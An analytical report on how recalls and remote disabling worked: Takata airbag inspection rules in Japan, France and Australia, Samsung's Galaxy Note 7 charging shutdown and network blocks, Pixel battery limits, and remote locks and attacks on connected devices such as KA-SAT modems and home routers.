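The completion rate rose from 87.9% just before the rule took effect to 95.0% a year later, even though new recalls had added about 640,000 cars. In May 2020 the ministry extended the rule to about 240,000 more unrepaired cars, mostly because their airbags were now more than nine years old. Another 260,000 were due to be added automatically, according to MLIT's *タカタ製エアバッグのリコール未改修車両を車検で通さない措置の拡大について* (2020).

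The ministry rarely had to use its new power. It refused about 28,800 certificates in the first year, while the number of unrepaired cars facing refusal fell by about 511,000. Most owners who acted must have done so before their inspection, as the ministry had urged.

MLIT does not explain how it counts scrapped cars. Its total of 21 million recalled cars never shrinks, although many date from the early 2000s, and owners cannot have brought in 99.6% of the total for repair. The "completed" figure therefore almost certainly includes cars scrapped with their original airbags. Unlike the ACCC, MLIT gives no breakdown from which to calculate a separate repair rate.

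### France's late start

The first known French death came in September 2018, in Guadeloupe, when Japan's recall was already more than 90% complete. Auverlot and Ledenvic (2025) investigated the French delay for the government in *Mission relative aux véhicules équipés d'airbags de la marque Takata*. They found that Takata had told European carmakers that the explosions in the United States came from faults at its Mexican factory. Several carmakers therefore chose to monitor their airbags rather than replace them, and the last of these began recalls only in 2020.

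By mid-June 2025, 2.5 million French cars were under recall, and 1.7 million of them also had a "stop-drive" notice, the French counterpart of the American "do not drive" warnings. The government had just extended the notices to 800,000 more cars after a woman died in Reims, according to ETSC's *France orders immobilisation of 800,000 vehicles over Takata airbag risk* (2025).

These notices did little to compel owners to act. Auverlot and Ledenvic attributed the slow repairs partly to the lack of any incentive or obligation to replace the airbag quickly. They recommended banning the sale of cars under a stop-drive notice and creating new powers to suspend the registration of cars whose owners ignored a final warning.

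The mission found that the best campaigns in mainland France had taken four or five years to reach 90%, while others had barely passed 40%. It blamed the age of the cars, owners who did not understand the danger, and a registration file too inaccurate to identify many current owners. The rates are measured against lists from that file, so if it still contains scrapped cars, as old registers tend to, the true rates are somewhat higher.

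Until 2026 the French government put most of its pressure on carmakers. In April 2025 the transport ministry ordered 30 of them to write to owners again, search for new addresses when nobody answered, and put a tool online for checking individual cars, according to its written reply that June to the member of parliament Aviragnet in *Défaillance des airbags Takata*. Carmakers that failed to comply faced financial penalties.

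In France, an unrepaired car under a stop-drive notice has automatically failed its roadworthiness test since 1 January 2026. According to Service Public's *Takata airbags* (2025), it cannot pass until one of the brand's own mechanics has repaired it. The Connexion's *French contrôle technique test to also check for faulty airbags* reports that the owner may drive it only until midnight on the day of the test, in practice straight to a garage. Cars under an ordinary recall still pass, with a note on the inspection report. Journal Auto's *airbag takata* reports that 1.35 million cars faced failure and that the government aimed to clear them within two years.

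In earlier inspections, between March and mid-June 2025, inspectors put a recall warning on the reports of more than 225,000 cars. At that rate, the rule might reach about 1.5 million cars in two years, the normal interval between inspections in France. The ministry counted just over 2 million unrepaired cars at the time. The remaining quarter may be scrapped cars that are still on the register, or cars whose owners skip the test.

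### Repairs in the French overseas territories

In June 2025, France's hot, humid overseas territories, such as Guadeloupe, Martinique and Réunion, had about 70,000 unrepaired cars, a little over 3% of the national total. *Airbags Takata* (Jaussaud, 2026) reports that these territories account for 20 of the 23 deaths the transport ministry had linked to the airbags by November 2026. A national completion rate counts a car in Lille the same as one in Martinique, so it is a poor measure of how fast the danger is falling.

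Repair rates were also clearly lower overseas, partly because there were few places to get the repair done. J2R Auto's *Airbags Takata* reported that BMW had no local dealers in Guadeloupe and Martinique. In its reply to Aviragnet, the ministry described an unnamed carmaker that ran up €435,000 in penalties before it restored a working arrangement for replacing airbags in Guadeloupe. Fining owners there would have achieved little, because they had nowhere to take their cars.

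One vehicle in ten on the road in Martinique was potentially dangerous, according to RCI's *Campagne Takata Martinique* (2025). Local campaign organisers checked cars at shopping centres over two weekends in July 2025, so they did not need the owners' addresses.

Some mainland owners also have no carmaker to organise a recall. The Swedish brand Saab no longer has a company that can do this, so about 10,000 French owners have to pay for the new airbag themselves (Loupia, 2026, *Takata*).

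### The French counts in 2026

The member of parliament Chavent, in *Airbags Takata*, put the number of unrepaired cars at 1.8 million in October 2025. Caradisiac's *Airbags Takata* (2026) put the number of potentially dangerous cars at 1.3 million in July 2026. If the two counts cover the same cars, the total fell by about 55,000 a month, compared with roughly 70,000 a month between June and October 2025, before any car could fail its inspection. The new inspection rule has therefore not produced a visible surge in repairs.

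According to Jaussaud, carmakers repaired 2 million vehicles between the end of March 2025 and November 2026, about 100,000 a month. The number still awaiting repair fell more slowly because the government and carmakers kept adding cars to the recall. Neither source gives monthly repair figures, so the effect of the inspection rule remains uncertain.

### Whether the penalties raised the rates

Monthly repairs in Australia rose sharply before the country had a compulsory recall or any penalties for owners, from 44,533 in July 2017 to 128,759 in August and a peak of 133,689 in September. The death in Sydney occurred in July, the government issued a public safety warning on 5 August, and it formally proposed a compulsory recall on 21 September. Publicity and the threat of an order on suppliers fit this timing better than registration rules do. By the end of October 2018, just before South Australia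 began refusing registrations, suppliers had made 62% of all the repairs in the campaign.

There were also few registered cars left for the sanctions to affect. When South Australia extended its registration refusals in August 2020, they affected about 300 registered cars, according to the South Australian Government's *All cars with “critical” defective Takata airbags to be refused registration* (2020). AFMA's *Victoria acts to take deadly airbags off our roads* reports that Victoria had just over 400 registered cars with alpha inflators when it announced its sanctions. Some owners elsewhere may have booked a repair because they feared a penalty, but nobody seems to have counted them. South Australia's rule may have been more useful for keeping unrepaired cars off the road than for prompting repairs, since it also barred about 8,600 unregistered cars from returning without a repair.

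The duties on suppliers probably did more than the penalties on owners. By early 2018, five of the nine companies that had run voluntary recalls had replaced no more than half of their inflators. Three years later, no large supplier had more than 3% of its vehicles still open, although that figure excludes vehicles deemed complete. Parts also became easier to get during those years. In 2017, suppliers had told the ACCC that they could not meet its proposed timetable because of global shortages and limited workshop capacity. Penalties on owners could not have sped up repairs while parts were unavailable.

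Many unrepaired cars in Japan were exempt from the inspection rule and provide a rough comparison group. About 1.64 million were exempt at the end of April 2018, and new recalls added about 640,000 over the following year. By the end of April 2019, 66% of these cars had left the unrepaired list, compared with 69% of the cars subject to the rule. This small difference may understate the rule's effect, since the cars subject to it were under older recalls and their owners had already ignored several notices. Some owners of exempt cars may also have thought that the rule applied to them.

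Announcing the rule may have mattered as much as enforcing it. The number of cars facing refusal fell by more than half between August 2017 and the end of April 2018, before the ministry had refused any certificates. But the wider recall campaign was also speeding up, so the threat of refusal cannot explain the whole drop.

Japan took an early lead in repairs. Gardner Web's *Japan Leads U.S. in Takata Airbag Inflator Replacements*, published when the known death toll was still six, gave repair rates of about 70% in Japan and 12% in the United States. The American recall was more than five times as large, which made parts harder to find, but observers also pointed to Japan's stricter inspection law. Regular inspections bring nearly every car in use to a garage, where a mechanic can tell the owner about the recall even if the car can still pass without the repair.

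Australia's 99.9% rate is 21 points higher than the 79% that NHTSA reported for the first ten US priority groups in December 2020, partly because the two countries count differently. Australia's 93% rate, which excludes written-off and stolen cars much as American recall statistics do, is about 14 points higher than the US figure. Some of that remaining gap may be due to differences in the age of the cars, which the national totals do not adjust for.

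Penalties may matter most near the end of a campaign, once letters have stopped working, but eventually they too reach few of the remaining cars. By late 2023 the Japanese ministry was refusing only about 115 inspection certificates a month. Some 34,000 cars in the first group were still on its unrepaired list, more than five years after the rule took effect, so hardly any of them can have been turning up for inspection. Many have probably not been driven in years, and anyone still driving one has been doing so without a valid certificate.

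## The Galaxy Note 7 and disabling by software update

An inspection rule can make a defective car illegal to drive, but the car still runs. Samsung could disable the Galaxy Note 7, a smartphone whose battery sometimes caught fire, because it could change the software on phones it had already sold. In the winter of 2016–17, after two recalls, Samsung sent out an update that stopped the remaining phones from charging.

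Owners returned an unusually large share of the phones. Samsung's *Our safety promise* reports that more than 96% of 3 million phones worldwide had been returned by 23 January 2017. A day later, *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* (Kaye, 2017) put the US response at 97% and rising. Kaye chaired the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator that oversaw the American recall. But most of the phones came back before the update went out, and neither Samsung nor the carriers seem to have published how many phones the update disabled.

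### Two recalls in six weeks

Samsung launched the Note 7 on 19 August 2016, and reports of fires soon followed. On 2 September the company announced a recall of at least 2.5 million phones in ten markets. The formal US recall came on 15 September and covered about 1 million phones, according to CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016).

The fires had two unrelated causes, which Samsung disclosed only the following January. Consumerist's *Samsung Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures* (2017) describes both. Each battery had a thin separator between its positive and negative electrodes, which can short-circuit and start a fire if they touch. In batteries from one supplier, a corner of the casing pressed on the negative electrode and deformed it. Samsung found this fault before 15 September and saw that its other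 supplier's batteries did not have it, so it moved all production to that supplier. With the CPSC's permission, it began handing out replacement Note 7s within days. But inconsistent welding had left sharp burrs in the new batteries, and some of these pierced the separator.

The recall brought in many phones but mostly replaced them with new Note 7s that could also catch fire. By 27 September Samsung had recovered more than 60% of the recalled phones in South Korea and the United States, according to Fortune's *Samsung Says It Has 60% of Recalled Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2016). About 90% of the customers who exchanged their phones had chosen another Note 7, so only around 6% of the original buyers had given up the model. If about 90% also chose another Note 7 in the United States, owners there had handed in some 600,000 phones and taken home about 540,000 new ones.

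Samsung ended production on 11 October. The second US recall followed two days later and covered about 1.9 million phones, including the million from the first recall. This time the recall applied to every Note 7, whatever its serial number or purchase date, so nobody had to tell safe phones from dangerous ones. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) lists 96 US reports of overheating batteries, 13 of burns and 47 of property damage.

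### How a disabling update reaches a phone

The maker writes the update and adds a digital signature, a code computed from the update with a secret key. The phone checks the signature with a matching public key and refuses to install the update if the check fails. Signing prevents outsiders from disabling phones with fake updates, but anyone who stole the secret key, or could force the maker to use it, could disable every phone that accepts its signatures.

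Mobile carriers then test the update on their networks and decide when to send it to their customers. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, later listed the time needed to work with other companies among the main reasons security updates reach phones late. According to Inside Privacy, the agency found that carriers' involvement can make updates more stable but can also delay them. A carrier can block an update to the phones it supplies by refusing to send it, unless the maker has another way to deliver it.

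The phone then has to be switched on, connected and able to install the update. A phone left switched off in a drawer won't receive it, though that phone is also less likely to catch fire until somebody charges it. Some owners put off updates because they are inconvenient, and others actively resist them. Android Police (2017) found Note 7 owners on Reddit and XDA, a forum for people who modify their phones, discussing how to block the recall updates. An owner who has replaced the manufacturer's operating system may never receive those updates.

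Once installed, the update also has to remove the danger. A charging limit reduces the energy in a battery but does not repair a pierced separator, and the phone may still be usable in some other way.

### From a 60% cap to no charging at all

Samsung began with a mild limit, announcing on 13 September that a wireless update would soon cap the Note 7's charge at 60%, or 2,100 of its 3,500 milliampere-hours. The rollout began in South Korea, and Yoon (2016), in *Samsung encouraging Note 7 replacements*, described the update as obligatory. Samsung presented it as a temporary safety measure, but the shorter battery life also gave owners a reason to visit a service centre.

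Europe got a similar update on 31 October, as Android Authority's *Samsung issuing update to European Note 7s limiting battery to 60%* (2016) reported. Samsung announced the cap for the United States on 4 November, along with a reminder that appeared whenever an owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen. One American owner told TechRadar's *Still using your Galaxy Note 7?* that the update had downloaded automatically. The owner could postpone the installation only temporarily, and then lost phone service for about 45 minutes.

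On 9 December Samsung (2016) announced the harshest step, an update that would stop US phones from charging and "eliminate their ability to work as mobile devices". The company planned to release it on 19 December and distribute it within 30 days. Each carrier chose its own date. Popular Science lists T-Mobile on 27 December, AT&T and Verizon on 5 January and Sprint on 8 January. Sprint's date was 87 days after the second recall.

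Even after this update, owners could still run the phone from a wall socket or a car charger, as Rash (2016) pointed out in *Samsung to Send Out Note7 Software Update to Totally Disable Charging*. That hardly mattered for fire safety, since the battery would no longer recharge, but the update would have been a poor way to stop someone from using the phone as a computer.

Samsung moved more slowly in South Korea. In December The Korea Times (2016) reported that the company was considering further limits on charging but had not decided whether to cut Korean phones off. *Samsung may not kill off the Galaxy Note 7 in South Korea* (Josh L., 2016) quoted an anonymous industry source who predicted strong consumer opposition and thought Samsung might have to wait until owners had returned 95% of the phones. The Korea Post reported in early January that Samsung would lower the charging cap to 15%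 from the following Monday. *Samsung tightens Note 7 battery restrictions here* (Lee, 2017) reported that Korean owners could decline that update. A Samsung spokeswoman told Lee that the company had to agree its measures with regulators and carriers in each country.

Samsung announced only in late March 2017 that it would stop Korean phones from charging altogether, as SamMobile's *Samsung will completely disable Galaxy Note 7 battery charging later this month* (2017) reported. Owners there had already returned almost 97% of the phones, so Samsung used its strongest measure when few customers were left to object.

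### Verizon's refusal

Verizon, which had 114 million wireless subscribers, at first refused to send the update that would stop the Note 7 from charging. It argued that customers without another phone might be unable to reach family, emergency services or a doctor during the holiday travel season. T-Mobile also cited customers' safety, but as a reason to send the update. Both risks were real, as a faulty battery could also burn its owner.

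The refusal lasted about a week. On 15 December Verizon agreed to distribute the update, but it did not explain the change, as Pressman (2016) noted in *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones*. Verizon (2016) said it would wait until 5 January so that customers could make calls over the holidays. It kept to that date, according to Farooqui (2017) in *Verizon kills the Galaxy Note 7 with last software update*. Verizon was no slower than AT&T and three days faster than Sprint, so its objection may have caused little delay. If Verizon had kept refusing, Samsung would have needed another way to disable Verizon customers' phones.

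The update did not reach everyone. On 17 January Verizon told Pressman that thousands of its customers were still using the phone (*Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones*, 2017). It planned to redirect all their outgoing calls, except those to 911, to customer service. It also threatened to bill them for the full price of the phone, since they had already received refunds.

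Rerouting calls addressed Verizon's earlier objection because owners could still reach emergency services. It also worked on phones whose owners had blocked the update, since the carrier made the change in its own network. But these phones could still charge, so the rerouting pressured owners without removing the fire risk.

### Network blocks in New Zealand, Australia and Canada

Other countries had earlier blocked the phones through the mobile network. New Zealand's carriers agreed to refuse service to every Note 7 from 18 November 2016, according to the New Zealand Telecommunications Forum's *Samsung Note 7 Blacklisted by Telecommunications Industry* (2016). Each phone transmits a unique number, called an IMEI, when it connects to a network. The carriers added the recalled phones' IMEIs to the blocklist they already used for lost and stolen handsets. The block required no software update,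 so owners could not avoid it by refusing one.

A blocked phone could still catch fire. The Next Web's *Samsung blocks Galaxy Note 7 from New Zealand mobile networks* (2016) noted that the phone would still work offline and on Wi-Fi, and the block did not stop it from charging. The block gave owners an incentive to return the phone. It would come closer to disabling a stolen phone, because a handset without mobile service is worth less to a thief.

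Australia followed on 15 December. Gizmodo Australia's *Samsung Is Cutting The Galaxy Note7 Off From Australian Mobile Networks* (2016) reported that Telstra, Optus, Vodafone and the smaller companies that use their networks would all take part. Owners therefore could not get around the block by switching carriers.

Canada combined limits on the phone with a network block. Samsung Canada (2016) planned to restrict charging and turn off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth from as early as 12 December. On 15 December, the network block would cut off calls, texts and mobile data, although the phones could still dial 911. Samsung sent owners daily warnings in the meantime. Android Central's *Canadians won't be able to use a Note 7 on any network* reported that this would affect about 4,000 of the roughly 39,000 phones sold in Canada. None of the three countries seems to have published return figures from after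 the cut-off, so the effect of the blocks is unknown.

### How fast the phones came back

Most of the published return rates come from Samsung.

| Date | Place | Share returned | Limits on the remaining phones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2016 | South Korea and US | Over 60% (first recall) | 60% cap in South Korea | Fortune |
| 25 October 2016 | Europe | About two-thirds | 60% cap six days later | Android Authority |
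| 4 November 2016 | US | Nearly 85% | 60% cap and pop-ups within days | Samsung |
| 7 December 2016 | Canada | Close to 90% | Network block from 15 December | Samsung Canada |
| 9 December 2016 | US | Over 93% | Charging stop announced | Samsung |
| 11 December 2016 | South Korea | About 80% | 60% cap | The Korea Times |
| 20 December 2016 | South Korea | 85% | 60% cap | Josh L. |
| 4 January 2017 | South Korea | About 94% | 15% cap announced | The Korea Post |
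| 10 January 2017 | South Korea | Over 95% | Optional 15% cap | Lee |
| 23 January 2017 | Worldwide | Over 96% | Varied by country | Samsung |
| 24 January 2017 | US | 97% | Charging stop on all four big carriers | Kaye |
| 24 March 2017 | South Korea | Almost 97% | Charging stop announced | SamMobile |

The September rates are not comparable with the later ones, because the second recall added the replacement phones. The US total of 1.9 million also includes the million phones from the first recall, many of which owners had already returned. Someone who swapped one Note 7 for another may therefore account for two recalled phones. Estimates of Korean sales range from about 500,000 to 950,000, and the higher figure may also include replacements.

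The US remainder is easier to follow. On 4 November about 15% of 1.9 million phones were missing, or roughly 285,000, the figure in Salvatore F. (2016), in *Samsung says about 85 percent of Note 7s have been returned*. On 9 December the missing share was 7%, or 133,000. The half-life over those 35 days was:

35 × ln 2 / ln(285,000 / 133,000) ≈ 32 days

At that pace, about 49,000 phones would have remained unreturned by 24 January. Kaye's 97% implies about 57,000, which gives a half-life of 38 days since 9 December. Consumerist reported the same 97% for mid-January, which would shorten the half-life to about 30 days. These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but they suggest that the phones came back at about the same speed before and after Samsung announced the charging stop.

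A steady pace could still mean that the announcement helped, because recalls normally slow towards the end and the last 7% of owners had already ignored two recalls and months of warnings. For most of those weeks, the update had also not yet reached the phones. By comparison, the number of unrepaired Ford Rangers in the Takata recall took about four months to halve.

South Korea's returns were less steady. Between 20 December and 4 January, the share of phones still missing fell from 15% to 6%, a half-life of about 11 days, while the only limit on the phones was the old 60% charging cap. Samsung ended an offer to swap the Note 7 for other Galaxy phones that month, so a deadline may have prompted returns, although The Investor reported that the exchange programme would continue until the end of January. After 10 January, with the optional 15% cap in place, the missing share took more than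 ten weeks to fall from about 5% to 3%, a half-life of around 100 days.

### Phones returned and phones disabled

Samsung has the returned phones, so they are almost certainly neutralised. The state of the unreturned ones is much harder to know, because each may have installed the update, been left switched off in a drawer, been thrown away or stayed in daily use.

In December, the analytics firm Apteligent found that worldwide use of the Note 7 still exceeded that of several newly launched phones, including the LG V20 and the OnePlus 3T, according to Android Authority's *Galaxy Note 7 reportedly still being used more than LG V20* (2016). The only published indication of how many US phones avoided the block on charging is Verizon's report that thousands of its customers still used the Note 7. Verizon gave no exact number and did not say how many phones the update had disabled.

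Suppose that Verizon's customers held a third of the 57,000 missing US phones, or 19,000. If the "thousands" still working meant 2,000, almost 90% of the 19,000 were out of use. If it meant 9,000, just over half were. Some of those phones would have stopped being used even without the update.

Across the United States, returns alone neutralised about 97% of the phones. The total share neutralised cannot have been much above 99.9%, because even 2,000 working phones are about 0.1% of 1.9 million. The disabling update can therefore have added at most about three percentage points, and the public figures do not show how much it added.

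Phone makers may not know how many phones installed an update either. An FTC inquiry into eight manufacturers found that many kept no regular records of how long carriers took to test updates or how many phones installed them, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth. Samsung may have counted the Note 7s that installed the update to stop them charging, but it does not seem to have released the number.

### What else brought the phones back

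The timing of the returns limits how many of them software can account for. Nearly 85% of the US phones had come back before the November cap and pop-ups, and more than 93% before Samsung announced the charging stop. The announcement and the update together can therefore explain at most about four percentage points of the final 97%.

The fastest fall in use probably came before either measure. Leswing reported in *Lots of people are still using the recalled Samsung phone* that usage on a Thursday in mid-October was as high as on 2 September, when the first recall began. Many people had swapped one Note 7 for another. If about a million of the phones were still in use in the United States then, the number must have halved roughly every 12 days to reach 285,000 by 4 November. The million is a guess based on sales before the first recall, but a much smaller starting figure would still imply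 a faster decline than the later one, when the number halved every 32 days.

Owners had several reasons to return their phones that October. The Note 7 had cost between $850 and $890, and they could get a full refund or exchange it for another model. Samsung added a credit of up to $100 for those who stayed with the brand. By contrast, a car owner with a faulty airbag gets only a repair, which takes a morning. The Note 7 was also new, so the carriers and shops that had sold it usually still knew who had bought it.

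VentureBeat reported that the United States made it illegal in October to fly with a Note 7, even one that was switched off. Airline staff kept announcing the ban to passengers until 10 January, and Samsung posted staff at the country's 22 largest airports to take phones back. Because people who had never owned a Note 7 also heard the announcements, it became embarrassing to be seen with one.

Publicity had achieved less without a good remedy. Digital Trends reported that almost two weeks after the first recall, existing owners were using their phones about as much as before. News of the fires was already widespread, but replacement Note 7s had not yet arrived in US shops. Later, some parcel companies made returns harder by refusing to carry the phones.

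Tim Baxter, the president of Samsung America, gave most of the credit to the phone's own connection, telling Consumerist that Samsung could reach owners through the recalled product. Samsung and the carriers sent 23 million text messages, about 12 for every recalled US phone, and the pop-ups appeared on the phone. The Takata carmakers had to search utility bills and knock on doors to reach owners. Samsung's advantage depended on the network connection, not on the ability to disable the phone.

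Pamela Gilbert, a former executive director of the CPSC, said that a 97% return rate was almost unheard of and that rates were often below 50%. The refund, flight ban, constant publicity and direct messages overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Disabling had the best chance of making a difference among the last few per cent of owners, who had kept their phones despite everything else.

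### Battery limits on Google's Pixel phones

Google has since used battery-limiting updates as a remedy without asking for the phones back. In January 2025 it sent an automatic update to the Pixel 4a, first sold in 2020. Android Authority found that the update lowered the maximum voltage of batteries from one supplier from 4.45 to 3.95 volts, which cut their charging capacity by 56%. In Australia the update became part of a formal recall, and the ACCC (2025) asked owners to check whether their phone was affected and had received it.

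The Pixel 6a followed in July 2025. Google's *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025) describes a mandatory, automatic update for every phone of that model. The update limits the battery only on phones that Google has identified as at risk, and only after 400 charge cycles. The owner gets a warning at 375 cycles. Once the limits start, the battery holds less charge and may charge more slowly, but the phone otherwise works as before.

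Google also offered owners of affected phones a free replacement battery or other compensation. If a repairer fits a new battery, the phone lifts the limits. The offer ended on 8 July 2026, but the limits remain on phones that still have the old battery.

Owners who keep a working phone have less reason to block an update than the last Note 7 users had, and Google does not need to collect any phones. But the limits only reduce the risk of overheating, whereas a returned phone can no longer burn its owner. The results are also harder for outsiders to check. Samsung could count returned phones, but a software-only recall can be measured only by counting installed updates, and Google's account of the Pixel 6a programme does not include that count.

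## Manufacturer locks and destructive attacks on connected devices

Samsung could not disable American Note 7s without the mobile carriers' help. Many other devices take commands directly from their maker or network operator, without approval from the owner or a carrier. Makers have disabled stolen televisions, looted farm machinery and solar inverters sold without the maker's permission. In 2022 and 2023, attackers disabled satellite modems and home routers on a far larger scale. At the height of the modem attack, large numbers of modems across Europe went offline in about 45 minutes.

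The attacks are better documented than the locks, because no maker has published an exact count of the devices it locked.

### Locks on stolen televisions and tractors

In July 2021, during unrest in South Africa, looters attacked Samsung's distribution centre at Cato Ridge in KwaZulu-Natal. A Samsung director confirmed the attack to TechCentral on 13 July. By 28 July, Samsung (2021) had activated a block on the televisions stolen from its warehouses. The company says the thefts began no earlier than 11 July, so it activated the block within 17 days of the first theft.

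Digital TV News' *TV Block Function implemented on Samsung TVs in South Africa* (2021) explains that when someone connects a television to the internet, a Samsung server reads its serial number. If the set is one of the stolen ones, the block disables all its functions. According to The Next Web's *Samsung says it can remotely brick any of its TVs* (2021), Samsung had already installed the feature on every television it sold, so it did not have to distribute an update first.

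Samsung could order the block quickly, but each stolen television stopped working only when someone connected it to the internet. A thief who watched broadcasts through an aerial might never trigger the block. Samsung's stated aim was to make stolen sets harder to sell, which did not require blocking every one.

MobileSyrup noted that the number of stolen sets is unknown, and Samsung did not report how many it had blocked, so nobody can calculate a completion rate. In case it blocked a set by mistake, Samsung offered to restore it if the owner sent proof of purchase and a valid television licence. The company has not said how many owners had to do this.

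The following spring, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that GPS receivers on the machines showed some of them travelling more than 700 miles to a village in Chechnya. When the people holding the combine harvesters tried to start them, they found that someone had locked the machines remotely.

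This account comes from one unnamed contact in Melitopol, who described only the harvesters as locked. Other machines had gone to a nearby village, so the number disabled may be well below 27. The Drive noted that the reports did not identify who had disabled the harvesters. No lawful user seems to have lost a machine to the lock, since all the equipment came from the dealer.

Nobody has reported that the lock was lifted or broken. According to the contact, the holders had found consultants in Russia who were working on a way around it, and they could still sell the harvesters for parts. The lock made the machines useless for farming, at least for a time, but did not lead to their return.

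### Solar inverters that failed an authorisation check

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses. In November 2024 some American homeowners found that their inverters had stopped working and were displaying a message telling them to contact their dealer. The Chinese company Deye had made the inverters. The American company Sol-Ark sells Deye's hardware under its own brand, but these units carried the Deye name, and other sellers had imported them without authorisation.

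Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that "a few inverters" had shown the message, all of them in the United States, and denied controlling them remotely. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and automatically display the message if the check fails. The company presented this as a safety measure, because its contracts bar distributors from selling inverters in the United States that are not certified to American safety standards.

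Other accounts differ on the scale and the mechanism. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported shutdowns in three countries and said that only inverters without an internet connection would keep working. If that is right, the check depended on the connection, and Deye could have decided centrally which inverters should fail, even if no employee sent a command to any particular house. EG4 Electronics (2024) said the on-screen messages mentioned exclusivity agreements, which suggests a commercial motive as well as a safety concern. But EG4 sells competing inverters and had an interest in presenting the episode that way.

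Unlike the South African looters, many of these users had probably done nothing wrong. In *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, a solar installer who posts as solarken had heard that many owners did not know their unit was unofficial until it stopped. Rossmann Group's consumer-rights wiki also lists lawfully bought inverters among those disabled. A forum post and a wiki are weak evidence, but Sol-Ark itself referred to the "consumer households" that had purchased the inverters. Most of the people who lost power equipment were therefore not the importers who had broken Deye's rules.

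Deye advised owners to contact their seller, or Deye itself, about getting regulatory approval. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions but offered the households equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of 2024. Some owners may have had their old inverters unlocked, but neither company has reported a general unlocking.

### The satellite modems and the home routers

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes a gradual loss of modems from around 03:02 UTC. The losses sped up at about 04:15, and large numbers of modems across much of Europe left the network over the next 45 minutes.

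The router attack took place between 25 and 27 October 2023. Black Lotus Labs, the security research team of the telecoms company Lumen, found in *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024) that hundreds of thousands of home and small-office routers had gone offline at a single American internet provider. Lumen did not name the provider, but Reuters linked the outage to Windstream, according to Mobile Europe's *Threat actors destroyed hundreds of thousands of routers from one service provider*.

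| | KA-SAT modems | US home routers |
|---|---|---|
| Devices lost | 40,000 to 45,000 | Hundreds of thousands |
| Time elapsed | About two hours | Up to 72 hours |
| Share of the operator's devices | Under 45% | Roughly 15% to 49% |
| Replacement | Nearly 30,000 new modems shipped in 34 days, with more to follow | New hardware needed, duration unpublished |

Mark Colaluca, Viasat's chief information security officer, gave the modem count at a security conference in August 2023. According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, he also said that KA-SAT served more than 100,000 customers. If each customer had one modem, the attackers disabled less than 45% of the total. The share was higher in Ukraine, where Viasat lost most of its active modems.

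A network-wide percentage probably understates what the attackers could do. All the disabled modems were in one consumer section of the network, and Viasat has not published how many modems that section had. Colaluca believed the attackers "had specific targets in mind", so they may not have tried to disable every modem within reach.

The router figures are less certain. Lumen at first counted more than 600,000 lost routers, the number given in IT Brew's *Lumen reports rare ‘tailor-made’ router compromise (and the security you can control)* (2024). Black Lotus Labs revised its report a week after publishing it, and now believes that the attack mainly hit ActionTec routers and that the provider may have taken other models offline itself to limit the damage.

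Internet scans showed 49% of the provider's devices disappearing, so the attack disabled at most that share. The lab also counted about 179,000 fewer internet addresses with an ActionTec device on 28 October than on the day before. If the original 600,000 and the 49% describe the same drop, the provider had about 1.2 million visible devices, and the one-day drop was about 15% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the one-day comparison misses any router that failed earlier in the attack.

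The revision also weakens one argument that the damage was deliberate. Black Lotus Labs had reasoned that a manufacturer's faulty update would normally affect only that company's models, but it now thinks that most of the damage was to one company's models. It is still highly confident that there was an attack, because it traced connections from the provider's network to servers that distributed malicious software. However, it never recovered the part of the software that destroyed the routers.

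### Recovery took far longer than the damage

Viasat's modems were not physically damaged, and a factory reset could restore them. An over-the-air update restored some, but for many others the company found it quicker to send a new modem. Most of the damage seems to have occurred within 45 minutes, but by 30 March the replacement effort had lasted about a month and the company had shipped nearly 30,000 modems to distributors.

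Aerospace America repeats a more favourable claim, that most connectivity returned within "several days". Viasat's report uses that phrase for the time the network took to stabilise fully, and the company was still supplying replacement modems in the fifth week. According to Colaluca, thousands of the disabled modems never worked again.

Viasat had some of the same trouble as the carmakers in the Takata recall. It sold the service through distributors and had to rely on them to find out which customers needed a new modem. A second attack flooded the network with requests, which stopped restored modems from coming back online.

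The router owners had no such reset option. Techdirt's *Mysterious Malware Attack Destroys 600 Routers On One ISP In 72 Hours* (2024) reports that support staff told callers the whole unit needed replacing, and that Windstream sent out new routers without explaining what had happened. The figure in the headline is an error, and the article itself gives more than 600,000. There is no public record of how long the last customer waited for a replacement.

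Both attacks affected people the attackers may never have considered. The loss of KA-SAT disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, and Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service. Viasat reported that the attack spared the government customers it managed directly, but CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* lists modems used by Ukrainian military and government bodies, which had presumably bought the consumer service, among those disabled. Much of the router provider's territory was rural, and Black Lotus Labs warned that some residents may have lost access to emergency services.

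### Why the modems stopped so quickly

One management system could send commands to tens of thousands of KA-SAT modems at once. The modems were online almost constantly and were similar enough for the same commands to work on all of them. Once the attackers had access to the management system, they could send commands without approval from a carrier, a regulator or the owner.

The operation lasted only about 13 hours, from the intruders' first login attempts at about 5 p.m. local time in Italy on 23 February to the end of the mass disconnection. They had probably spent much longer studying the network, since Colaluca said that they understood it deeply in some respects.

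Samsung also had a single channel to its South African televisions and needed nobody's approval to disable them, but because they were not constantly connected, it had to wait for each thief or buyer to go online. Deye's inverters were an intermediate case, because they checked their authorisation regularly but could generate power without the internet.

Uniform hardware seems to have mattered in the router attack too. The complaints that first drew Black Lotus Labs' attention concerned two ActionTec models, the T3200 and the T3260. The provider did not tell Lumen how the attackers got in, so it is unknown whether they also used a central management channel. If they had to infect the routers one by one, that could help explain why the attack lasted days rather than minutes.

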